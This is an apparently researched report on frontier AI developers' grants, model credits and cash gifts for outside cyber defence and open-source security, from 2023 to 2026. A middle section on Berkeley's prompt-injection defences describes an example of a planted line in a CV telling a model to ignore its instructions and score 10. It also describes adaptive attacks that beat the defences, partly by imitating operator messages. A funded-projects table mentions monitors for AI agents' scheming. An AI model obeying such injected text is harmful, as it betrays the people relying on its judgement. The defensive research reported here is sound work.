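# Voluntary giving by AI developers for cyber and societal defence

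## What counts as voluntary giving for outside defence?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Since 2023 they have offered money, training, staff time and free or cheap use of their models to outsiders who protect software, essential services, elections and public health. The announced sums have grown very fast. In June 2023 OpenAI opened a $1 million cybersecurity grant fund, which it planned to hand out in steps of $10,000. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) to help water utilities, grid operators, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source software projects defend themselves.

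The second figure is a thousand times the first, but the two are not directly comparable because the 2023 fund could pay in cash as well as in credits. The 2026 commitment consists of subsidised access to Daybreak, OpenAI's set of models and tools for cyber defence, plus training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI wants defenders to use it within six months. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, described the billion as credit against OpenAI's own products. Model credits are prepaid use of a developer's models, which the developer values at its own prices and does not exchange for cash. They are one form of in-kind support, which also includes model access, training and staff time.

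The word "subsidised" leaves the arithmetic open as well. If a utility pays half of a $100,000 bill, the gift is $50,000, or, on a generous way of counting, the whole $100,000. The Next Web, in *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*, noted that OpenAI has not said what discount its $1 billion represents. (The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit, pledged a different $1 billion in March 2026, which Fortune (2026) reported was for health research and for softening AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health.)

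### Why outside defenders need help

A model that can find mistakes in a program can find them for anyone who has access to the model. OpenAI accepted this in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), as did the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that does not sell models, in *Tipping the Scales* (2025). In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes asking ChatGPT to check the security of his very simple personal website. ChatGPT found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes, which is the only step an intruder would have needed, and then spent about an hour fixing them.

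Restricting the best models to vetted defenders gives them some extra time, but perhaps not much. Brockman says several companies have released models with downloadable weights whose cyber skills are only a few months behind those of the best models.

Attackers and defenders can now find flaws easily, but fixing them still takes someone with the time and authority to do it. Many of the most exposed organisations have almost nobody who can. In late July 2026, hackers disrupted the controls of water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities, including Braham, a city of about 1,700 people with two public works employees. According to *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, 2026), the city disconnected its treatment plant from the internet, so staff then had to be inside the building to change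 anything. The mayor said that another employee or new security technology would strain the city's budget, which depends on state aid that has stayed flat while costs rise.

The hackers who targeted U.S. water systems that July may not have needed AI. According to the federal cyber agency, cited in eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*, they reached industrial controllers that utilities had left open to the internet and changed the controllers' addresses and passwords. AI makes it easier to look for openings like these in many more places.

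Braham's water system is of ordinary size for the United States. The Congressional Research Service, in *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), counts nearly 49,500 systems that serve the same homes all year, and 81% of them supply 3,300 people or fewer. Federal law requires larger systems to assess the risks to their computers, but not small ones. David Hinchman (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, listed the sector's other problems: too few skilled staff, old equipment that cannot take modern protections, and clean-water rules that compete for the same money. However, the small systems serve only 7% of customers, and large systems have weaknesses too. The Congressional Research Service also cites a 2024 federal assessment of 1,062 large systems, which found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 that supply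 about 26.6 million people. Help that goes only to the poorest utilities would therefore reach many organisations but relatively few customers.

For more than 20 years, federal money allowed the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sends threat warnings to state and local bodies, to offer free membership. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled the funding in 2025, and the centre began to charge. Eight months later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre's membership had fallen from 18,574 organisations to 5,618. OpenAI's 2026 pledge includes a training pilot with the centre, so the company has promised private support to a body that recently lost its federal funding.

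Much of the software these bodies run contains open-source code, which anyone may use. Maintainers look after this code and accept or reject changes to it. In a survey that Help Net Security reported in *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*, 60% of maintainers were unpaid hobbyists. AI has so far added to their work. In Axios's *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), the technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some now receive hundreds at once, and each report may take two to eight hours to review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool curl, stopped paying rewards for reports after a year in which, by his estimate, fewer than 5% were legitimate. If that review time and that share of legitimate reports held for one project, a volunteer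 would spend at least 40 hours reviewing reports for every real flaw.

Free use of a good model meets only part of the need. The Next Web observed, in discussing the water utilities, that software that reads code and sorts alerts helps an organisation that has someone to read the output.

### Where the boundary runs

Outside defence means protective work by people or organisations other than the developer, on systems the developer does not own. This definition excludes several things that a company might list under the same heading in an annual report.

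A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who report security flaws. When a developer pays one for flaws in its own chatbot, the public may well be safer, but the developer is securing its own product, so the payment doesn't count as outside defence. The same goes for the measures Brockman describes at OpenAI, where models check the company's code and sort its security alerts. If a developer had paid for the bounty on curl, that would have counted as outside defence.

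Grants for research on the safety of the developer's own models also don't count as outside defence, because the researchers are outsiders but they study the donor's product. Some programmes don't fit wholly in either category, so each grant has to be classified separately. One of the three aims of OpenAI's 2023 fund was to find ways of measuring how skilled AI models are at cyber tasks. A grant for that is close to product testing, whereas a grant from the same fund for software that patches flaws automatically is plainly outside defence.

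Political donations are harder to exclude, because the donor can make a fair argument for them. Anthropic has given a total of $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and has forbidden the group to spend it on influencing the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). The company's stated reasons include the thousands of serious software flaws that one of its models found. A good law might protect more water plants than any number of credits would. Still, the money pays for public education and advocacy, not for repairing systems. Including it would also badly distort the picture of giving for defence, since it is more than three times the largest joint gift of cash to open-source security that developers announced in the spring of 2026.

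That joint gift is the clearest case of giving that counts. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The recipient is independent, and two security initiatives inside it manage the money. The donors depend on open-source code themselves and will benefit from the repairs, but self-interest does not disqualify a gift. Anthropic also gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which said the money would help pay for build systems, security processes, project services and community support. Only some of that is strictly security work, so $1.5 million is an upper limit on how much of the gift counts.

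A discount to a large bank is the most awkward case. *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing for Cybersecurity* (Via Satellite, 2026) lists JPMorganChase as a partner in Glasswing, a trusted access scheme that gives vetted defenders a model the developer withholds from the public. Notebookcheck reported that Anthropic set aside $100 million in model credits for participants and set a price of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Protecting the bank's systems is outside defence because they do not belong to Anthropic, but the discount may not be a gift. Software companies often cut prices for big customers, and an ordinary discount is a term of sale. Credits that a developer commits to a declared defence programme do count as in-kind support, whoever receives them. But a credit that saves JPMorganChase money it could easily have spent is no evidence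 that help is reaching the Brahams, so support for the two groups should be recorded separately.

A discount for public bodies counts only if the product is for defensive work. OpenAI offers every verified government entity its Daybreak Blue models, which handle common defensive work, at half the commercial price. This counts as support for outside defence, worth at most the half that OpenAI does not charge. In December 2026, OpenAI also offered California's state and local agencies 50% off their use of ChatGPT Enterprise, in *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants*. That discount does not count because the product is for general office work.

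### From pledge to use

A gift passes through four stages, and the amount can shrink from one stage to the next. A pledge is the sum the developer announces. An award is the part it assigns to a named recipient. Payment is the transfer of cash into a bank account or credits into a user account. Use is what the recipient consumes.

Suppose a developer pledges $10 million in model credits to water utilities. It awards $50,000 each to 120 applicants, or $6 million in total, and the other $4 million goes unawarded because no one else qualifies. Forty of the 120 never finish the identity checks or never get the town council to approve the terms, so the developer pays out only $4 million in credits, to 80 accounts. The credits expire after six months. By then the average utility has used half of its credits, because the only employee who understood the tool also had to run the plant. The utilities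 therefore use $2 million of the $10 million announced in the press release, even though nobody has lied or broken a promise.

Each of these losses is possible in real programmes. Organisations request a share of OpenAI's $1 billion through a form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, which includes a warning that expressing interest "does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access" or a timeline. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Daybreak* page still presented the $1 billion as an offer. By early December, halfway through the six months, no figure for awards or use seems to have appeared. Maximum amounts should be read with similar caution. After the attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities "up to" $1 million in free credits, access and technical help, which could mean any smaller amount.

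Cash gifts are usually easier to verify. The Apache Software Foundation published its own notice of Anthropic's donation, which is stronger evidence than a donor's statement that it plans to give. But the transfer is only a payment, and a foundation may take a year or more to turn the money into an audit or a salary.

### Public goods and who pays for them

A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A repaired flaw in a free software library is close to a pure public good, since everyone who installs the update is safer, including companies that never gave the project anything. Model credits are not public goods, because once one utility spends a credit, nobody else can use it. But a fix the utility finds with those credits can become a public good if the utility shares it.

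Free riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. A bank that runs on open-source code and gives nothing to the people who maintain it is a free rider, and so is a frontier developer that waits for its rivals to fund repairs to that code.

A voluntary contribution is money or support that a developer gives without a law, licence or court order requiring it, even if the developer gives under pressure. In August 2026, more than 150 organisations backed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that asked frontier developers for "significant funding" and hands-on support for defenders with small budgets. A developer that contributes in response to such a letter is giving voluntarily, because it could ignore the letter without breaking any law.

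In this report, a mandated contribution is a payment the law requires from the developer, such as a levy or a compulsory payment into a fund. The American rule that larger water systems must assess their own risks is also a mandate, but it falls outside this definition because the defender has the duty and bears the cost.

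## What have the research grant programmes funded?

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program began in 2023 as a $1 million fund for research and new tools. OpenAI strongly preferred practical projects and suggested many, including software that patches flaws automatically, tools that sort security alerts, and help for programmers moving old code into safer languages. It ruled out offensive projects and asked applicants to plan to share their results as widely as possible, which could let a small grant benefit many people.

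### OpenAI's first 28 projects

OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme has received far more applications than it has funded. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reported more than 600 applications after a year. By March 2025, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), the company had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, an acceptance rate of less than 2.8%.

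The size of the grants is harder to establish, because neither progress report gives amounts. The average should be at least $10,000, the smallest increment, and at most about $35,700, which is the original $1 million divided among these 28 projects. It could be higher if OpenAI added money without announcing it. Even $35,700 is well short of a security engineer's annual salary, and any part of a grant that arrived as credits could not go towards a salary. In 2025 OpenAI also introduced credit-only microgrants for quick prototypes.

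The 2024 report named eight grantees, and four of them were plainly working on outside defence:

- Coguard, a company that uses AI to find badly configured software, a common cause of break-ins.
- A team at Boston University that was trying to make models better at finding and fixing flaws in code.
- A group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that was designing AI agents to respond to intruders on a network.
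- Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an individual grantee, who created a workshop and a free starter kit for students, journalists, investigators and security staff.

Three others worked on the security of AI systems themselves. Adam Breuer's laboratory at Dartmouth was developing ways to stop attackers from reconstructing the private data used to train a model. Mithril Security built tools that let people send data to an AI provider without exposing it even to the provider's administrators. David Wagner's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text hijack the model that reads it.

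The last of the eight, a team at MIT, explored how to automate red-teaming (simulated attacks that test a system's defences) and tried out AI agents in hacking contests. Its work is hard to classify because defenders could use the results to test their own systems, and OpenAI could use them to learn how well its models hack.

About half of the eight grants OpenAI named went to outside defence. OpenAI chose the eight as highlights, so the projects it did not name may have had a different mix.

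Some grantees had completed work by then. Mithril had published its code and a paper on its design, and Bernadett-Shapiro had offered training to investigators of atrocity crimes and to intelligence students at Johns Hopkins University. OpenAI reported these outputs but not how many people used them. It had also given free ChatGPT Plus accounts to "many" people in cybersecurity and was about to extend the offer to ChatGPT's team and enterprise versions, starting with a research and education network in Uganda.

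### The Berkeley work on prompt injection

Wagner's group is the easiest grantee to follow because it published its methods and other researchers then attacked them. OpenAI did not tie its grant to particular papers, so other funders may have paid for some or all of the work described here.

Suppose a company asks a model to score job applicants' CVs from 1 to 10. One applicant adds a line in tiny print telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and output 10. The model may well do so, because it receives the company's instructions and the applicant's CV as one continuous text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

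*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), which Wagner co-authored, compares this to an old weakness in the telephone network. Voices and control signals once travelled over the same channel, so a caller could make free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone into the handset. The fix was to give control signals their own channel, and StruQ tries to do the same for language models.

It has two parts. First, a program puts the instructions and the data in separate sections, divided by reserved markers, and deletes anything in the data that could be mistaken for a marker before the model receives them. Second, the team trained the model to treat the sections differently, using a mix of ordinary examples, in which it should follow the instruction, and examples with an extra instruction planted in the data, which it should ignore.

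The team tested StruQ on Llama and Mistral, two model families with downloadable weights, against at least 15 kinds of attack. It assumed that the attacker knew the format and could write anything in the data but could not change the company's instructions. Attacks written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automated attacks succeeded more often. When a second language model repeatedly rewrote the injected text, StruQ cut the success rate against Llama from 97% to 9%. When the attacker used the target model's internal calculations to pick the most effective characters, StruQ cut the rate only from 97% to 58%. The team acknowledged that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

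The group's next method, SecAlign, trained the model on tampered texts to prefer an answer that did the real task over one that obeyed the injection. The published results were good. But *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by Meta and Berkeley researchers including Wagner, found that SecAlign badly damaged larger models when they worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. The training examples had always put the injection at the end, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. For an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request. When a user asked one such model to read a file of landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

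To fix this, the researchers moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data. They also had each model write its own training answers so that it would not learn another model's style. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools, moving the planted instructions raised the share of tasks that a large Llama model completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. Planted instructions succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. The team released two defended models that companies may use commercially.

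Later attacks overcame both defences. Most of the injections in the earlier tests were fixed in advance, but a determined attacker can watch how a defence responds and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) described an attacking model that learned by trial and error in this way. The model got past StruQ, mostly by imitating messages from the system's operator, and the paper concluded that Meta-SecAlign offered essentially no protection against attackers who adapt.

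*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on one small model. Averaged across those defences, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. The defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks, including Meta-SecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. This is better than "essentially no protection", but still too risky for an agent with access to a bank account.

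A later paper, *SecPO* (2026), trained models on stronger injections and reported much better security than Meta-SecAlign against adaptive attacks, with no loss of usefulness. On six benchmarks in science, mathematics and following instructions, a small Llama model averaged 47.5% with the new defence and 46.9% with no defence.

If OpenAI's grant did help to pay for this work, it contributed to public code, two public models and a standard that researchers try to beat with later defences. That is a good return for a programme whose average grant was probably below $36,000. The work is still research, not finished protection, and it would not have helped the Minnesota water plants, whose attackers got in through exposed industrial controllers.

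It is debatable whether the grant counts as outside defence. OpenAI said the laboratory was working with it to make language models more trustworthy, which is close to product research. A few months after the first version of the StruQ paper, another team published a broader scheme with several levels of trust, which OpenAI built into its GPT-4o mini model. The StruQ paper treats that scheme as a generalisation of its own, although this does not prove that OpenAI took the idea from Berkeley. But the Berkeley group ran its tests on other companies' models, and anyone who builds an application on a language model can use the results. It seems fairest to record the grant as model research with some benefit for outsiders.

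### From research to large-scale use

In February 2026, OpenAI committed $10 million in model credits through the grant programme. The commitment appeared in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which mainly announced a trusted access scheme. OpenAI wanted teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, an entry in a grants directory, quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme would now focus on "large-scale deployment of our models".

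OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first four recipients of its $10 million pledge in April. Socket and Semgrep work on the security of the components that other companies use to build their software. Calif and Trail of Bits pair AI models with human experts to find vulnerabilities. OpenAI did not say how much each would get.

Two recipients have described the award. Socket uses OpenAI's models in the system that checks newly published open-source packages for malicious code. Semgrep (2026) confirmed that it was one of the first four recipients and said that most security teams already sort through more findings than they can act on, a problem that AI coding tools have made worse.

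All of this is outside defence, and it is nominally ten times the size of the original fund, but the new money has narrower terms. A university group with a promising idea and no record of fixing software was a natural applicant in 2023 but would struggle to qualify in 2026. Credits are also more useful to a company that already runs models in large volumes than to a laboratory that needs to hire someone.

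The terms on sharing also changed. In 2023 OpenAI asked for every project to serve the widest public benefit, but its February 2026 notice does not mention licensing. If a security company uses its credits to find a malicious package and warns only its own customers, OpenAI has in effect subsidised a commercial product.

### The AI Safety Fund

The largest joint research fund came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In October of that year, the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* promised more than $10 million from those four companies and four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. Neither this announcement nor later ones divided the total among the eight donors, so crediting the full $10 million to AI developers overstates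 their giving by an unknown amount.

The Fund's main purpose was to find better ways of testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The Forum presented it partly as a way to keep a promise its members had made at the White House to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in the companies' own AI systems. Because outside defence was never the Fund's main aim, it would be unfair to judge it as a failed programme for that purpose, and equally wrong to include all of its money in a total for outside defence.

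The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024, to researchers it had approached, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts that round at $4 million for 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. The recipients worked on biosafety tests, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities and ways to spot deceptive behaviour by AI.

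The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two finished products. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote 322 questions, many using original laboratory images, to test whether a model can give practical help when an experiment with viruses goes wrong. SecureBio made the test available to regulators and academics as well as companies' safety teams. Nemesys Insights produced about 1,000 prompts that test how far a model could help someone develop a bacterial weapon.

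This kind of work may well protect the public, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability can restrict it before release. But that protection comes through the donor's product, and the work does not directly strengthen the defences of any hospital or public health laboratory.

The Fund invited open applications for its second round in late 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on cybersecurity, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. Most of its topics concerned how well models can carry out cyberattacks or how much they improve people's performance on cyber tasks. Every project had to focus on frontier models, so a proposal to secure water plants by ordinary means was ineligible. Another AI Safety Fund *RFP* (2024), on AI agents, offered up to $500,000 for work on supervising agents, verifying their identity and authenticating synthetic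 media. In both calls, the Fund said that it was independent of its donors and would not reject applicants for criticising them.

Applications closed in January 2025. In June the Meridian Institute, which ran the Fund, announced that it was shutting down, and the Forum took over management. The Forum made the awards in November, about ten months after the deadline, and Meridian's closure may explain part of the wait.

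The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* followed in December. It listed 11 winners from more than 100 proposals. They shared just over $5.2 million, an average of about $473,000. That is roughly 13 times the average for OpenAI's 28 projects, which could have been at most about $36,000 from its original $1 million. The table classifies the 11 projects by their titles, the only description the announcement gives.

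| Grantee | Subject of the project | Outside defence? |
|---|---|---|
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting biological threats from proteins that mimic others | Yes |
| Morgan State University | How people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools | Partly |
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents | No, studies models |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of AI agents | No, studies models |
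| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks | No, studies models |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safeguards and their attackers | No, studies models |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-designed experiments | No, studies models |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people, probably concerning industrial control systems | No, studies models |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | No, studies models |
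| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber risks from agents that can operate a computer | No, studies models |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents | No, studies models |

Only the Caltech project clearly defends people outside the AI companies, since a detector for dangerous proteins protects them whatever tool the attacker used. The Morgan State study is harder to classify. Its results might help a small security team decide whether an AI tool is worth having, but the study would also measure what the models can do. The calls capped each project at $600,000, so these two grants came to at most $1.2 million, less than a quarter of the round. Some of that money came from the philanthropic donors.

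The annual report gives the Fund's total size as $12 million. The two rounds left at most $2.8 million of that, before any running costs. (The director's letter in the same report says the Forum had "allocated" more than $10 million through the Fund, which exceeds the total of the two rounds, and the report does not explain the difference.) The Forum intends to spend the remainder on narrow research projects on urgent obstacles in AI safety and security, so little of it is likely to reach outside defenders.

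The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still described the same plan in August 2026 and listed no third round. In September, the Forum's *Publications* page, which lists its announcements, had nothing about the Fund dated after December 2025. Nearly three years after the launch, then, the donors had announced no second contribution, although the companies among them had grown a great deal since.

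### Clinics, a hacking contest and alignment research

Developers have also supported research and training that more clearly helps outside organisations defend themselves. Google, for example, has given money to university cybersecurity clinics, where students help local organisations that cannot afford consultants. This funding also helps train people to do security work, which model credits do not.

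Several developers also gave model credits to teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that automatically find and repair software flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest. These credits also helped defend systems outside the developers' own, because they supported work on open-source code that the developers do not own, although the contest also showcased their models' abilities.

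OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which funds research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend, rather than on defending other people's systems. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the project. The project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 of them, in fields from mathematics to cognitive science. OpenAI's contribution is more than five times the size of its 2023 cybersecurity fund.

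Smaller developers have begun to make similar offers. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines promised up to $50,000 in credits per grant for safety research on models with downloadable weights. Most of this research is again the study of models, but one suggested topic is closer to outside defence: whether training can make a model better at finding and fixing flaws while improving its ability to exploit them as little as possible.

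## How much have developers given to open-source security foundations?

Frontier developers have given or pledged roughly $35 million to $38 million to open-source foundations since 2022, nearly half of it in 2026. This is far less than OpenAI has offered water utilities and small banks, but most of it is cash.

### How open-source security is organised

Most open-source projects depend on a few maintainers, but many large ones also have a foundation that holds the money, employs any staff and runs shared services. The Python Software Foundation, for example, supports the Python programming language and runs the Python Package Index, where programmers download add-on code. The Apache Software Foundation does a similar job for hundreds of projects.

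Two initiatives inside the Linux Foundation specialise in security. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) develops standards, tools and free courses, and the Alpha-Omega fund makes grants. According to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*, Google and Microsoft started the fund in February 2022 with $5 million. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had joined them by the time of the *Alpha Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024).

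An earlier attempt began in April 2014, after researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library, which encrypted much of the world's web traffic. The flaw let anyone on the internet read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and it helped other neglected projects. In 2020 the Linux Foundation replaced it with OpenSSF. By 2023 Alpha-Omega was paying for another audit of OpenSSL.

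### How a cash gift becomes a repair

Companies give money to Alpha-Omega through the Linux Foundation, and the fund makes grants to projects or to the foundations that support them. The donors keep some influence over where the money goes. AWS says these companies work with maintainers and other specialists to direct it to the most critical projects.

An audit is probably the simplest thing to buy. Alpha-Omega paid for an audit of vLLM, a program that runs language models. The security firm X41-DSec did the work with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit that arranges such reviews. Maintainers usually have to act on the findings and recommendations themselves, so an audit adds to their work before it improves security.

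In 2024 Alpha-Omega helped to staff security teams at ten organisations, including the Python Software Foundation and RubyGems, which distributes code written in Ruby. An engineer paid by a foundation can answer reports, write fixes and improve the systems that many projects share.

Other grants remove a weakness from a whole ecosystem. Programmers have often used a long-lived access token, which works like a password, to publish their packages. Anyone who steals the token can publish a malicious version under the programmer's name. Trusted publishing replaces the token with a credential that expires quickly. In 2025, the Rust Foundation used Alpha-Omega's money to finish introducing trusted publishing on crates.io, the main source of packages for the Rust language.

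### The gifts of 2026

Anthropic made the first large gift of the year. In January it promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, according to Willison's *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* (2026). The money is mainly for security but also supports community grants and the foundation's running costs, so only part of it counts as outside defence. Three months earlier, the foundation had withdrawn its application for a $1.5 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. Anthropic's gift in effect replaced public money that the Python Software Foundation had decided not to take.

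The joint gift of $12.5 million followed in March. The Linux Foundation named seven donors, but GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Google DeepMind to Google. *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) grouped them into five companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. AWS said its share was $2.5 million. This is exactly a fifth of the total, which suggests the five companies paid equal shares, although the Linux Foundation did not state the other four amounts.

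Three weeks later, Anthropic appeared to give another $2.5 million. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, Zemlin (2026), wrote that Anthropic was giving that sum to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, alongside its much larger offer of model credits. Anthropic described the two gifts together as $4 million in direct donations.

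Anthropic's $2.5 million probably appears in both the March and April announcements. The April sum matches what Anthropic's share of the March gift would have been, and it went to the same two recipients through the same foundation. AWS described its own $2.5 million as "additional" to its earlier support, whereas Zemlin did not describe Anthropic's gift as an addition to the March one. Neither announcement settles the matter. Excluding GitHub's fund, the cash gifts of 2026 come to $15.5 million if the March and April sums overlap and $18 million if they do not.

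GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which combines money with security training for maintainers, is harder to count. GitHub expanded it in March by $5.5 million in "Azure credits and funding", according to daily.dev's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service, so an unknown part of the $5.5 million is in-kind support. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) shows partners including American Express, Shopify, Stripe and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation as well as Microsoft, so some of the fund's money may not come from AI developers.

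| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Google and Microsoft | Alpha-Omega | $5 million | Not stated |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million | Two years |
| March 2026 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million | Not stated |
| March 2026 | GitHub, with partners | Secure Open Source Fund | $5.5 million, partly in credits | Not stated |
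| April 2026 | Anthropic | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $2.5 million, probably part of the March gift | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Apache Software Foundation | $1.5 million | Not stated |

The table leaves out most of what developers gave between 2022 and 2025, because Alpha-Omega's donors did not announce every contribution. A better guide is the fund's own grants, which by March 2026 numbered more than 70 and were worth over $20 million. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits AWS, Google and Microsoft with funding it, and the bank Citi has since joined them. Adding the $20 million to the cash gifts of 2026 gives the total of $35 million to $38 million. Alpha-Omega has already awarded the $20 million, but much of the 2026 money may still be a pledge, the word Google's executives used.

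The missing dates in the last column matter because a foundation cannot safely use a single gift to hire a permanent engineer. In November, after the discovery of flaws in the PHP programming language, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argued that open-source security needs sustained investment as well as fixes.

### What the money has bought

Alpha-Omega's record before 2026 is the best evidence of what the new gifts might achieve. It made ten grants to eight organisations in 2023. For 2024, it reports nearly $4.5 million in grants on its own website, but a version of the same text on OpenSSF's website gives the total as nearly $6 million. In 2025, according to OpenSSF (2026), the fund gave $5.8 million to 14 projects, an average of about $414,000 each, and completed more than 60 audits and other security engagements. At that rate, the March gift would cover about two years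 of grants, or less if OpenSSF keeps a large share for its own programmes.

OpenSSF also reported that security engagements in 2025 fixed 52 vulnerabilities and set up five fuzzing frameworks, which test programs with malformed input to find faults. Much of the $5.8 million went on staff and safer ways of publishing code, which mainly help prevent future flaws and thefts, so dividing the total by the 52 fixes (about $112,000 each) would be a poor measure of its value.

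Individual results include fixes for two high-severity flaws in Node.js, which runs much of the web's server software. The Python Software Foundation improved its detection of malicious packages, and the FreeBSD operating system moved to a version of OpenSSL that will receive support until 2030. Work on a new system for releasing Apache software securely was slower, and six project committees were still testing it internally, according to Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025).

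GitHub's fund has led to 191 new CVEs, which are public identifiers for known security flaws, and has resolved more than 600 leaked secrets, such as passwords left in public code. A CVE only records that a flaw exists, so some of the 191 may not have been fixed.

All these figures come from the funds or their donors and count completed work. They don't show how many attacks the work prevented, or whether the funded projects became safer than similar projects without grants. The money probably still did some good, since everyone who uses the software can benefit from each repair. The harder problem is that the number of known flaws has grown much faster than the grants.

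### The flood of reports

Until recently, maintainers complained mostly about bad security reports, which led Daniel Stenberg to stop paying for reports on curl. Since the spring of 2026, they have also had to deal with large numbers of good ones. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026), OpenSSF's technology chief, Christopher Robinson, dates the change to the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, followed by OpenAI's cyber programmes. Robinson says that Stenberg, too, has come to see AI as useful for finding flaws.

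Even good reports take time to handle. Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL's security inbox rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were using the same tools and reporting the same flaws. Quincy Castro, the security chief of the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks with access to the best models had found flaws they were not equipped to fix.

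The donors have drawn criticism because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sell the tools that find the flaws, while unpaid maintainers must deal with the results. Eli Schwartz, an open-source developer, made this complaint in an angry message, which Perez (2026) quoted on a public security mailing list in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*. Schwartz accused these companies and others of putting users at risk, and contrasted their new security projects with 20 years in which maintainers lacked financial support.

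AWS accepted part of this when it announced its share of the March gift, saying that AI-generated reports were overwhelming maintainers and that the burden should not fall entirely on them. It argued in its defence that the same models can also help write the fixes, and that projects have never been able to find and fix bugs so quickly. Google's executives likewise said that the money would help maintainers move from finding flaws to deploying fixes.

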